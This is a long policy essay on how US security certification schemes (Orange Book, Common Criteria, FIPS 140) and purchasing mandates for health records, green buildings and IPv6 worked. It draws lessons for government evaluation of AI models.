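A sound encryption algorithm such as AES offers little protection if the product that runs it leaks the key. Since the 1980s the federal government has therefore required agencies to buy certain products only if outside specialists have examined them. It has used three schemes: the Orange Book for whole computer systems, the Common Criteria for security products in general, and FIPS 140 for encryption. In each, examiners had to certify complicated products that their makers kept changing. Evaluators of AI models would have to do the same.

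### What the Orange Book required

By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified, wanted to plan its occasional secret missions on a mainframe that people without security clearances also used. The Pentagon first paid contractors to build systems secure enough for this, then decided in the late 1970s to set criteria for commercial systems (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). In 1981 the NSA opened a centre for the work, later named the National Computer Security Center. In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover.

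| Class | What a system needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the class for systems that failed |
| C1 | Separation of users, who could restrict access to their own data |
| C2 | As C1, plus individual logins and a record of security-related actions |
| B1 | As C2, plus labels such as "secret" on data, with access rules that users could not override |
| B2 | As B1, plus a formal security policy and a search for hidden channels that could leak data |
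| B3 | As B2, plus a security core small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | As B3, plus mathematical proofs about the design |

In a C-class system, a file's owner decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system blocks anyone without clearance from opening a secret file, even if the owner would allow it. The centre expected vendors to earn C2 quickly, move on to B1, and then build the higher-rated systems it really wanted.

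### How an evaluation ran

*The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, a National Computer Security Center document from about 1996, describes how an evaluation worked. A vendor sent a proposal, and officials checked whether defence and intelligence agencies wanted the product and whether it could plausibly pass. Once the vendor's documents were complete, about five evaluators spent 7 to 10 days on a preliminary review, usually at the vendor's offices. During the evaluation, they studied the design, ran the vendor's tests and added their own. Senior evaluators reviewed the results, and products that passed went on a public list.

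Evaluators and vendors often disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the published book left them out. One of the draft's examples for C2, IBM's access-control product RACF, earned only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not meet the book's requirement that new files be free of data from deleted ones. Other disputes were harder to foresee, such as whether the channels that programs use to exchange messages were "named objects" and so needed their own access controls.

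Lipner also describes evaluators asking for detailed design documents at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required few. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators rather than for the engineers building the product, so the evaluators' requests created a form of paper compliance.

### "C2 by '92"

After seven years the centre had rated only 20 systems, 13 of them at C2, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, written in 1990. In July 1987, to create more demand, a government committee had ordered agencies and their contractors to have C2-level protection by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. The policy became known as "C2 by '92".

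Agencies applied the mandate unevenly. The National Academies looked at 30 requests for bids from 1989. Thirteen specified security standards from the centre or NIST, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because none on the market met it. Agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available and worked with their existing equipment.

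Lipner considers the policy a success on its own terms, because most vendors eventually had their standard operating systems rated and agencies could hardly buy an unrated one. But it seems to have taken years to work. His yearly figures total 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, and the centre had completed only 30 of them by the end of 1992. It completed 17 in 1994 alone.

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave one away. Businesses had no use for mandatory labels, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, the labels made the system almost unusable. The Computer Security Act of 1987 also hindered diffusion by barring the centre from evaluating products that were not meant to protect classified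 information. A company with only commercial customers therefore could not get a rating. C2 features such as individual logins and audit records are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

### Ratings for superseded products

The centre estimated that a C2 or B1 evaluation took about a year after the preliminary review. It recommended holding that review eight months before the product's release, so even on schedule the rating would arrive about four months after the product went on sale. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that evaluations often took two to three years. Some of the difference may come from when people started counting. GAO later found that vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract.

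Vendors developed and released products in cycles of three to six years, and the National Academies found that ratings often came after newer technology had replaced the product. Sybase, for example, began building a secure database system in 1985, aiming for a B1 rating. It released the product in February 1990, and the Air Force adopted it. But the centre had not yet finished its criteria for databases, so an official opinion was still at least six months away.

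Technical change could also make a current rating irrelevant. In 1990 no rated computer included network software, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). An agency that added such software to a rated machine voided the rating and introduced code nobody had evaluated. Because each class combined a fixed set of features with a level of scrutiny, the centre could not easily add network requirements without rewriting the whole scale.

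The centre handled new versions through a "rating maintenance phase". A vendor's own security analyst examined each change, and a board at the centre decided whether the new version could keep the rating. The guide, *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, limited this to C1, C2 and B1. Products with higher ratings needed an evaluation of the exact version, which made them the hardest to update.

The centre charged vendors no fee, but vendors had to pay for documents, staff time and any redesign. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, Smith reports one vendor's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million, while the commonly accepted figure for a roughly comparable European evaluation was $1 million. Smith, who worked for a security company, collected the official lists of the United States, Britain and Australia, which contained 242 evaluations from 1984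 to 1999. Since 1987, an average of 38% of each year's evaluations had been repeats, done either for a new version of a product or to satisfy another country's rules.

### The Common Criteria and the 2002 purchasing rule

European governments had developed a more flexible scheme. The vendor wrote a "security target" stating what its product was supposed to do, and a commercial laboratory checked the product against it for a fee. American companies increasingly had their products evaluated abroad. Smith found that fewer than a quarter of evaluations after 1996 took place in the United States. Laboratories in Europe had more capacity and lower prices, and the British government, unlike the American one, enforced its own rule to buy evaluated products. Because all these differences favored evaluation in Europe, we cannot tell from the figures how much effect enforcement alone had.

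The American and European schemes merged into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. Member countries accept many of one another's certificates, which spares vendors a separate evaluation in each country. The Common Criteria originally relied on seven "evaluation assurance levels", from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level meant closer scrutiny, not necessarily stronger security features.

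The United States then made evaluation compulsory for national security systems. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) explains that from July 1, 2002, agencies buying commercial security products for these systems had to choose ones certified under the Common Criteria or FIPS 140. Agencies could keep products they already had, and could defer compliance if no evaluated product used the latest technology. The American list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006.

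Of the 18 agencies GAO surveyed that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, most often help in choosing between products. Ten said versions on the list were not the most current, and seven could not find a type of product they needed. These are the best available figures on outdated certificates, although they count the agencies that reported the problem rather than the products affected.

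Vendors took about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could start. The price of an evaluation depended on the laboratory, the level and how many features the vendor included. The NSA also had to check each laboratory's work, and in fiscal 2005 it lost about ten of the people who did this. Their replacements needed 12 to 24 months of training. By February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation and five to seven more were arriving each month, so the backlog equaled about two years of new applications.

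Member governments eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail was not worth the effort. They moved towards protection profiles, which list the features that a type of product, such as a firewall, must have and the tests for those features. In March 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. *As You Like It*, by the testing laboratory atsec, puts the share of evaluations that used a profile at around 50% in 2012 and nearly 75% later.

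A profile makes results comparable and lets a vendor know in advance what the laboratory will test. But it leaves out anything its writers did not think of, and vendors may help to write it. Anderson and Fuloria describe European profiles for electronic signature devices that favoured smartcards after manufacturers lobbied. A smartcard has no screen, so malicious software on the attached computer could make it sign the wrong transaction.

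### FIPS 140 and the patch problem

FIPS 140 applies only to a cryptographic module, which is the chip, circuit card or software library that does a product's encryption. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to NIST. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay a fee before the review begins, and the report then waits until a reviewer is free. During the review, NIST, the laboratory or the vendor may cause a delay.

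Laboratory testing can be slow. A February 2026 copy of NIST's list of modules under test, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), had 218 entries, including at least one listed since August 2024. Slow cases stay on the list longest, so it cannot show how long testing typically takes.

A certificate covers one version of a module. *FIPS 140-3*, from Keyfactor, which sells encryption software, advises customers to check that the certificate matches the exact version they use, not just the product family. If a vendor repairs a flaw in validated version 2.1 by releasing version 2.2, the certificate still covers only 2.1, and the vendor must have the change reviewed. Until NIST accepts the change, an agency can run either the validated version with a known flaw or the repaired version, which NIST officially regards as providing no protection.

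NIST phased in the latest edition, FIPS 140-3, over several years. From April 2022, it accepted reports under the old edition, 140-2, only for module updates that did not extend a certificate's life. On September 21, 2026, all remaining 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list, as Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* reports. These certificates no longer support federal purchases for new systems, but AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* notes that existing installations do not automatically become unusable. NIST's *IUT List* for late November 2026 shows modules in testing under the new edition, including one for an aircraft's cockpit voice and flight data recorder.

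The new edition adds requirements on side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from clues such as a chip's power consumption. But Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3* reports that the edition follows an international standard from 2012, so the text was 14 years old when the transition ended. The new certificates last five years, according to Gervis's *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (2025).

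| | Orange Book | Common Criteria in the US | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government for the evaluators; vendor for preparation | Vendor pays the laboratory | Vendor pays the laboratory, which also pays NIST a fee |
| Who tests | NSA staff and federal research contractors | Accredited laboratories, checked by the NSA | Accredited laboratories, checked by NIST |
| What is frozen | One version in a set configuration | One version, and only the features in its security target | The exact version of the module |
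| How the test changes | Official interpretations and supplements for networks and databases | International revisions and new profiles | A new edition, with a transition of several years |

### Whether certified products were safer

Certification records contain names, dates and ratings, which are enough to count products and measure some delays. They don't show how often attackers broke into certified products. GAO found that the American scheme had never collected data on the flaws its laboratories discovered, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors.

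Officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products. This is some evidence of benefit, but it comes from people with a stake in the scheme and does not show how serious the flaws were. A vendor could pass by removing a flawed feature from the evaluation while still selling that feature.

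Lipner writes that evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others once independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s. That is a serious criticism from someone who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, but it does not rest on a controlled comparison. Widely used products are more likely to be certified and also attract more attackers, which could hide a real benefit of certification. A fair test would compare certified and uncertified products of the same type with similar numbers of users.

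Individual failures show more clearly what certificates left out. IBM's 4758, a device for protecting cryptographic keys, was the first to reach the highest level of FIPS 140. Anderson and Fuloria report that researchers later extracted keys by attacking the software that ran on it, which the certificate did not cover. Most customers had not known about this limit. Validation also missed the bug that disabled Dual_EC_DRBG in OpenSSL.

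Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later appeared in products it had passed. They also describe bank card terminals that a laboratory had evaluated against the banking industry's own profile. Tampering with a terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000, but testers found it trivial. The bankers' trade association had kept the results and the laboratory's name secret.

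### Testing products that change every few months

If a developer replaces an AI model every four months, a one-year evaluation ends when the model is three versions old. Testing therefore has to begin before release, and the tests required for release have to be short. In 1991, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* proposed a similar approach for computer systems, in which independent experts would review the design before release and then evaluate the product in use through audits and reports of security failures. The council accepted that early customers would have less assurance. That compromise suits tests of an AI model's reliability better than tests of whether it can help with biological weapons, where the harm could come before the first report.

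Evaluators also need a rule for updates. The Orange Book's rating maintenance relied on the vendor to explain what had changed, which is reasonable when engineers know which parts of the software they edited. Further training can change an AI model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so it would be safer to run a small fixed set of tests on every version and save the full evaluation for larger changes. The rule should let urgent repairs take effect immediately, with a deadline for testing them afterwards. Otherwise it would keep known flaws in use, as FIPS 140 can.

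Narrow tests for particular dangers would be easier to revise than an overall safety grade, and each should have an expiry date so that officials have to reconsider it. Officials should publish worked examples of what passes; such examples were removed from the Orange Book. Governments need to train reviewers before the mandate begins, since the Common Criteria's reviewers took one to two years to become proficient. Developers could still pay for the tests, but a public body should assign the laboratory, or at least publish the names of laboratories that missed serious flaws.

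Confidentiality agreements should allow laboratories to report summary data on the flaws they find and the repairs that follow. Officials could then compare those findings with later incidents, including those involving models that had passed. GAO found that the American Common Criteria scheme still had no such data after nine years, and the scheme could not demonstrate that its evaluations worked.

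## Health records and green buildings: natural experiments on government demand

Banks might have agreed on a common encryption algorithm without DES, and businesses might have ignored Ada even if the Pentagon had never required it. Historians cannot settle such questions, because they cannot observe the same industry without the mandate. Natural experiments provide better evidence. In these, a government programme reaches some organisations but misses similar ones, whose behaviour suggests what would have happened anyway. Federal payments for electronic health records created one, and so did California cities' rules for their own buildings.

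### Paying hospitals to go electronic

In 2008 only 9% of American general hospitals had even a basic electronic health record, a system for recording patients' information, placing orders and viewing test results. That figure comes from *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), published by ONC, the federal office that coordinates health technology. In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of its economic stimulus. Unlike GOSIP, the act rewarded use as well as purchase, paying hospitals and doctors who adopted certified systems and showed "meaningful use" of them. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three increasingly demanding stages, the first of which set clinicians 15 core objectives. From 2015, clinicians who did not take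 part received lower federal reimbursements.

Short-term acute care hospitals could claim the hospital payments, but long-term care, rehabilitation and psychiatric hospitals could not. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared the two groups in a 2017 *Health Affairs* paper. Their data came from national surveys of 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017) gives the yearly growth in EHR adoption for each group.

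| Average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records, in percentage points | Before the payments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would count all 11.0 extra points as HITECH's effect, including any that came from better software or changing habits. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change at ineligible hospitals, which leaves 11.0 − 3.2 = 7.8 points a year. Adler-Milstein and Jha put the effect at about 8 points.

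The subtraction is valid only if adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without HITECH, which is doubtful. *Hospitals Ineligible for Federal Meaningful Use Have Low Rates of EHR Adoption*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts early adoption at 12% among short-term acute care hospitals and between 2% and 6% among the ineligible types. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so the eligible hospitals may have been about to speed up anyway, in which case the 8-point estimate is too high. If HITECH also helped the ineligible hospitals, for example because vendors improved their products for a newly subsidised market, the estimate is too low.

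Adler-Milstein and Jha conceded that the ineligible hospitals were an imperfect comparison. In passages quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System*, they also said they could not separate the effect of the payments from the effects of certification or the regional support centres that HITECH funded. They suspected that HITECH worked because of a "sense of inevitability", since many hospitals already planned to buy electronic records and the money made the purchase a higher priority.

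A second estimate fits that suspicion. In *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals*, Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) studied independent hospitals, where adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. (They presumably counted a wider range of systems than ONC did, since their starting figure is much higher.) They estimated that without the payments, adoption would have reached 67% by 2011 and 77% by 2013.

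HITECH had paid hospitals $20.9 billion by the end of 2015. An additional eight percentage points a year for five years is 40% of eligible hospitals, or about 1,700, so the program spent roughly $12 million for each additional adopter. If most of these hospitals would have bought a system a few years later anyway, the payments mainly made them adopt sooner.

Electronic health records spread much less among hospitals that HITECH did not pay. ONC's *Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Hospital Service Type 2019-2021* (2022) reports that 86% of general acute care hospitals had a system certified to the 2015 standard, compared with 40% of rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption among rehabilitation hospitals had grown from about 4%, but more slowly. Payments did not always work, either. Adler-Milstein and Jha mention earlier studies of outpatient departments that found no effect from HITECH.

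### Records that stayed where they were

By 2014, 99% of general hospitals had a certified system, but only 23% did all four parts of record exchange: sending records, receiving them, searching for them elsewhere and integrating them into their own files. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) shows that share rising to 76% by 2025. Exchange therefore took more than a decade longer than adoption, although the meaningful-use rules had included it.

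In 2023, 71% of hospitals had routine access to the outside information they needed, but only 42% said their clinicians routinely used it, according to ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024). Only 16% sent care summaries to most or all of the long-term and post-acute providers they dealt with. HITECH had excluded long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals from its payments, which gave researchers a comparison group but probably also left gaps in the network.

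Certified systems also spread faster than working ones. In 2012, 91% of hospitals reported having a certified system, but only 44% had all the functions of a basic one. The gap did not close until 2018. This doesn't prove that hospitals complied only on paper, since some may have bought the software first and switched functions on later. But counting certified products would have badly overstated progress.

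The rules measured activity, such as how many secure messages a clinic sent, and critics quoted in *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* called the result "check the box" compliance. The requirements often did not fit how clinicians worked. Healthcare Innovation's commentary defends the programme but acknowledges that doctors had legitimate complaints about it and about software that was hard to use. Adler-Milstein and Jha also named usability as a remaining problem. These sources describe the burden on clinicians but do not measure the hours they lost.

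*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier studies and reports that reaching the meaningful-use threshold had no detectable effect on spending per patient or hospitals' operating margins. The evidence that electronic records improve safety is stronger, though it comes mostly from comparing hospitals with full systems to those with almost none.

Testing bodies certified each vendor's product before hospitals installed it. The programme also called for checks in real use, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* states that these "were never effective". This weakness matters for AI because customers connect a tested model to their own data and tools. ONC also later used the same certification scheme for rules on documenting AI in health software.

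### Green city halls and private builders

HITECH paid the organisations it was meant to influence. A purchasing mandate can influence private buyers only indirectly. To test whether this happens, Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required green construction for their own buildings between 2001 and 2008. Nine in ten of the rules named LEED, a rating scheme that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. Builders earn points for features such as bicycle racks or efficient energy use, and they receive a certificate if they earn enough. The rules in the main comparison did not bind private developers, so any increase in private LEED projects would count as diffusion.

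Cities that adopted a rule were larger, richer and greener than the rest, and their developers might have built green anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental concern. For example, they compared an adopting city of 60,000 people only with cities of 50,000 to 70,000 that had a similar share of Priuses. This left 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities. The two groups were also similar on measures not used in the matching, including income, education and solar installations. California's four largest cities had no suitable match and were excluded.

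For each year a rule had been in force, developers in adopting cities registered 2.1 more private LEED projects than developers in the comparison cities, an increase of about 30%. The cities themselves registered 0.56 more public buildings a year, so they followed their own rules. The number of local architects, contractors and other specialists who passed the LEED exam rose by 9.2 a year, or 22%, though this result is statistically weaker.

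Matching cannot remove every hidden difference between cities. A city council that passes a green rule may also speed up permits for private green projects, which would look like diffusion. Neighbouring cities without a rule are a useful check, because the council that passed the rule does not issue their permits. Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 such neighbours with 291 other cities and found that the neighbours had 12% more private LEED projects and 10% more specialists.

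The evidence is weaker when each city's trend before a rule is compared with its trend afterwards. Simcoe and Toffel found an increase within adopting cities, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The increase in neighbouring cities was statistically significant, but specialists there were already qualifying faster before the rules took effect. They may have been responding to public debate about the coming rules, as Simcoe and Toffel suggest, or green building may have been spreading across the whole region.

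### Who pays for the first specialist

Developers hesitate to plan green buildings if no local architect knows how to design them, and architects hesitate to train without demand. This is the excess inertia of Farrell and Saloner's model, here between two groups. A city can break the deadlock by promising work on green buildings.

Suppose learning the standard costs an architect $5,000 in fees and time, and each green project brings in an extra $2,000. One private client is not enough to justify the training, but three city projects are. The next private developer can then hire a qualified architect without having paid towards the training, because the city has covered this fixed cost of the supply chain. The LEED exam cost only about $350 in 2004, but Simcoe and Toffel treat accreditation as a sign of wider investments, such as distributors stocking suitable materials.

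Simcoe and Toffel tested two other explanations. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger where residents cared more about the environment. If the rules had worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices, the effect should have been larger in small markets with little competition. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern, although the estimates that used Prius ownership to measure environmental concern were imprecise.

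They also tested whether specialists lead to private projects rather than just following them. They needed something that changed the number of specialists near a city without otherwise affecting its developers, so they used green rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, a distance at which architects and contractors often work. Where such rules had raised the number of nearby specialists 2.7-fold, a city gained about 0.56 private LEED projects by 2008. In the other direction, each private project produced about three more specialists. A deadlock is possible only if both effects exist, but finding them does not prove there was one. The test fails if the green rules in those other cities reflect a regional trend that influences developers directly.

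The economist Kenneth Corts, whose work Simcoe and Toffel build on, found a similar pattern in 2010. When governments bought cars that could run on ethanol, local filling stations supplied more of the fuel.

Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional buildings saved energy, and they could not tell whether cities had backed the right standard. The main alternative was Energy Star, the Environmental Protection Agency's efficiency label, and switching to it would be costly for a region full of LEED specialists.

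### From local architects to worldwide software

In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard. Simcoe and Toffel cite a researcher named Siemens, who suggested in 2003 that this preference had encouraged innovation in energy-efficient electronics. The claim is plausible but hard to test by comparing cities, as they do, because manufacturers sell the same computers everywhere, so no city went without the more efficient models.

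AI has the same problem, which also changes how a mandate would spread. An architect's training benefits one region, but a developer that makes a model safer to win a federal contract can give the improvement to every customer at almost no extra cost. Manufacturers could do the same with a COBOL compiler. The developer can also build a separate version for the government, in which case private customers gain nothing. A contract rule is therefore more likely to spread the improvement if it covers the supplier's ordinary commercial product.

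The closest counterpart to LEED specialists would be AI model evaluators. Federal contracts could pay for their training and the first versions of their tests, and banks or insurers could then hire them. The building evidence supports this idea only where there is private demand and government is a large customer. LEED offices earned 3% to 5% more rent, so private developers had their own reason to want the certificate. Government accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, probably a far larger share than it has of AI developers' sales. Without private demand for test results, evaluators would depend on federal work.

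Evaluators would also have to keep learning. Their methods may be out of date after a few new models, whereas a LEED specialist could apply the same knowledge to many buildings. The government might therefore have to pay the fixed cost of learning repeatedly rather than once. HITECH took five years to move hospitals about halfway to electronic records, and developers would replace their models many times over that period.

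Officials could still design an AI mandate so that researchers can judge it. If some agencies had to collect evaluation results a year before others, researchers could compare how the two groups chose and used AI systems. But researchers would learn little about the models themselves, because both groups would be buying from the same few developers. A size threshold, such as the one in Anthropic's proposal, would let researchers compare companies just above and just below it, but there might be too few of these companies for the result to mean much.

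## Internet and security directives: measurements of what was deployed

Researchers studying electronic health records relied mostly on hospitals' survey responses, but outsiders can often check the use of internet technology directly. Anyone can connect to an agency's website and see whether it encrypts traffic or supports IPv6, the latest addressing system. However, a scan from outside reaches only public servers, and much of what federal mandates require is on internal networks.

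### Twenty years of IPv6 deadlines

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), in use since 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices now online. Its successor, IPv6, has a practically unlimited supply. Devices that use only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with devices that use only IPv6, so organisations that adopt IPv6 usually run both for years. OMB has ordered federal agencies to move to IPv6 three times.

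| Year of OMB's order | What agencies had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Make their main networks able to carry IPv6 | June 2008 |
| 2010 | Run IPv6 on public web, email and name servers | September 2012 |
| 2010 | Run IPv6 on internal software that uses the public internet | September 2014 |
| 2020 | Operate 20%, then 50%, then 80% of networked equipment without IPv4 | September 2023, 2024 and 2025 |

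OMB director Vought (2020) distinguished three stages of adoption in *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*. A system is "IPv6-capable" if it has working IPv6 features, "IPv6-enabled" once someone has turned them on for real use, and "IPv6-only" when it no longer uses IPv4.

The 2005 order required agencies only to be capable of carrying IPv6 traffic. Route Fifty's *Are you using IPv6?* (2008) pointed out that they did not yet have to turn IPv6 on. Under the *Demonstration Plan to Support Agency IPv6 Compliance*, an agency had to show that IPv6 traffic could pass through the devices in its core network. Its chief information officer then emailed OMB to confirm that the test had worked, according to IT World Canada. Shortly before the deadline, ten large agencies had sent the email, OMB expected the other 14 to follow within days, and no agency had asked for an extension.

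The transition to IPv6 cost the government little extra, because agencies were already buying IPv6-capable equipment as they replaced old machines. Some companies selling IPv6 products had said it would cost more than $10 billion. InternetNews' *What's Next for IPv6 in the U.S.?* quotes a contractor who saw the new equipment as a real benefit, since agencies could later turn IPv6 on without replacing their hardware. But agencies were not yet buying IPv6 connections, so, as with GOSIP, they had met the requirement without using the technology.

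### What NIST's monitor counts

The 2010 order covered public servers, which outsiders could check. Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) reported that most agencies missed the September 2012 deadline, although the number with IPv6 enabled had risen from about 11 to more than 250 in a year. Nephos6's *OMB 2012 Recap* (2013) quoted results from NIST's monitor, which detected IPv6 on 28.7% of federal web services, 25.5% of name services (which translate names such as nasa.gov into addresses) and 15.6% of email services.

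Progress after that was slow. FedTech (January 2025) cited Commerce Department data showing that nearly half of government domains were IPv6-enabled, more than 12 years after the deadline for enabling all of them. Federal News Network had earlier reported, citing data from the department's standards agency, NIST, that 12 of 25 large agencies had every domain either enabled or "in progress".

The monitor's definitions are generous. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* explains that a service counts as operational if at least one of its servers works over IPv6. In NIST's example from 2012, only three of the eight mail servers at ICANN, an internet organisation, answered over IPv6, but its mail service still counted as operational. A domain is "in progress" if, for example, its name service works over IPv6 but its website and email do not. On one day in February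 2012, the monitor rated 3 of the Commerce Department's 131 domains as operational, 25 as in progress and 103 as having made no progress.

NIST runs the same tests on companies and universities, but its industry list is a poor comparison group. It combines the Fortune 1000 with popular American websites and other domains that NIST chose to add. Some of the additions, such as ipv6.google.com, exist to offer IPv6, which raises industry's score.

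Other surveys found the federal government well behind. Singh's *The Web Looks IPv6-Ready Until You Look Beneath the Surface* studied 8,500 websites in 28 countries and found IPv6 on 37% of American government sites, compared with 76% of government sites across all the countries. India, which had ordered its agencies to adopt IPv6 by 2012, reached 93%. But Indian consumers also use IPv6 heavily, so the government figure may reflect a national trend as much as the order. Vietnam aimed for at least 90% by the end of 2024 but reached only 42%.

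Even a site that passes may not work without IPv4, because most pages load fonts, scripts and other files from outside companies. Singh found that only 47% of those companies' domains supported IPv6. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2025) applied a stricter test in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* and found that 12.5% of the 100,000 most popular websites were fully ready for IPv6.

### The 80% target

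None of these figures measures progress towards the 2025 target, which was for 80% of the computers, printers and servers on agencies' own networks to use only IPv6. A website can pass NIST's test while still supporting IPv4. Singh mistakenly compares the 37% with the target and describes it as the share of federal assets that are IPv6-only, but the study checked only whether websites supported IPv6.

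The best evidence on whether agencies met the target is indirect. HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, by a former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force, notes that by October 2025 no agency had publicly announced reaching 80%. Agencies usually publicise such achievements, so their silence suggests that most or all missed the target, but it does not show by how much. The conference paper *Improving transition to IPv6-only via RFC8925 and IPv4 DNS Interventions* reports that federally funded research centres were still struggling to retire IPv4 four years after the order.

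HSToday blames old software written for IPv4, tight budgets, a shortage of trained staff, and the lack of any penalty for missing the deadline. Many agencies also found that their equipment was IPv6-capable "in name only". It could carry the traffic, but the tools that monitored and secured the network were still built for IPv4. Vendors had often added IPv6 to satisfy a purchasing checklist and left out functions that worked in IPv4.

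A rule issued in December 2009 has required U.S. federal agencies buying network products to ask for IPv6 capability, with test results to prove it, unless their chief information officer grants a waiver. By July 2025 the official registries had 1,000 entries for tested products, according to *NIST USGv6 Test Program Achieves Significant Milestone for IPv6-Enabled Networks* (2025) by UNH-IOL, a laboratory that does the testing. The registries list products agencies could buy but don't record whether agencies turned IPv6 on.

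Agencies also had little to gain from turning on IPv6. Engineers had found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which Cisco (2025) says delayed the need for IPv6 by decades. Because parts of the internet still required IPv4, an agency that enabled IPv6 had to run both protocols, which meant more work and more equipment to secure. The savings would come only after it had dropped IPv4 completely.

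### Who turned IPv6 on

Home and mobile users adopted IPv6 much faster than offices, without any federal order. Less than 1% of Google's user traffic arrived over IPv6 before 2013, but by the end of 2024 the share was about 48% worldwide and 53% in the United States. Cisco attributes much of this growth to home and mobile networks. An internet or phone company can switch its customers to IPv6 without their noticing, while a large office has to check its own firewalls, monitoring tools and old applications.

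IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* examined 13,338 federal, state and local .gov domains and found IPv6 on 20.4%. Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors and gives its customers IPv6 by default, served 70.8% of the domains with IPv6. Only 2.4% were on networks that agencies ran themselves. If the Cloudflare sites had used providers without IPv6, the overall share of domains with IPv6 would have been about 6%.

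OMB's orders do not bind local governments, so comparing their domains with federal ones in IPinfo's data also gives a rough test of the mandate. In the mainly federal category, 27.1% of domains had IPv6, compared with 22.5% for fire districts and 16.7% for counties. The mandate may have added several percentage points, but small fire districts with modern web hosts did nearly as well as the federal government. The comparison is imprecise because IPinfo sorted domains by name and put any it could not place elsewhere in the federal category.

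The orders may have had more influence through suppliers. Before the 2012 deadline, agencies pressed vendors such as Akamai, which carried traffic for many federal sites, to support IPv6. CircleID (2018) reported that cloud and content delivery companies by then offered it by default or as a simple setting. Other customers could then use what agencies had asked for, as had happened with COBOL compilers. However, these companies were also preparing for a shortage of IPv4 addresses, so it is unclear how much federal demand contributed.

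### Encrypted websites and authenticated email

In October 2017, DHS ordered civilian agencies to encrypt connections to their public websites within 120 days. It also required them to adopt DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish instructions for how other mail systems should handle email that forges the domain's address. Agencies could only monitor forged email at first, but within a year they had to tell mail systems to reject it. Few agency domains had a DMARC policy when DHS issued the order, but most had one a year later.

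The spread of web encryption is harder to credit to DHS. OMB had already told agencies in 2015 to encrypt their public sites by the end of 2016, and free security certificates had become available. Google's Chrome browser began putting a "not secure" label on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords in January 2017, and extended it to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. An agency that encrypted its site that year avoided both missing a federal deadline and having visitors see a warning. Private websites, which faced the same warning but not the federal deadline, also moved to encryption.

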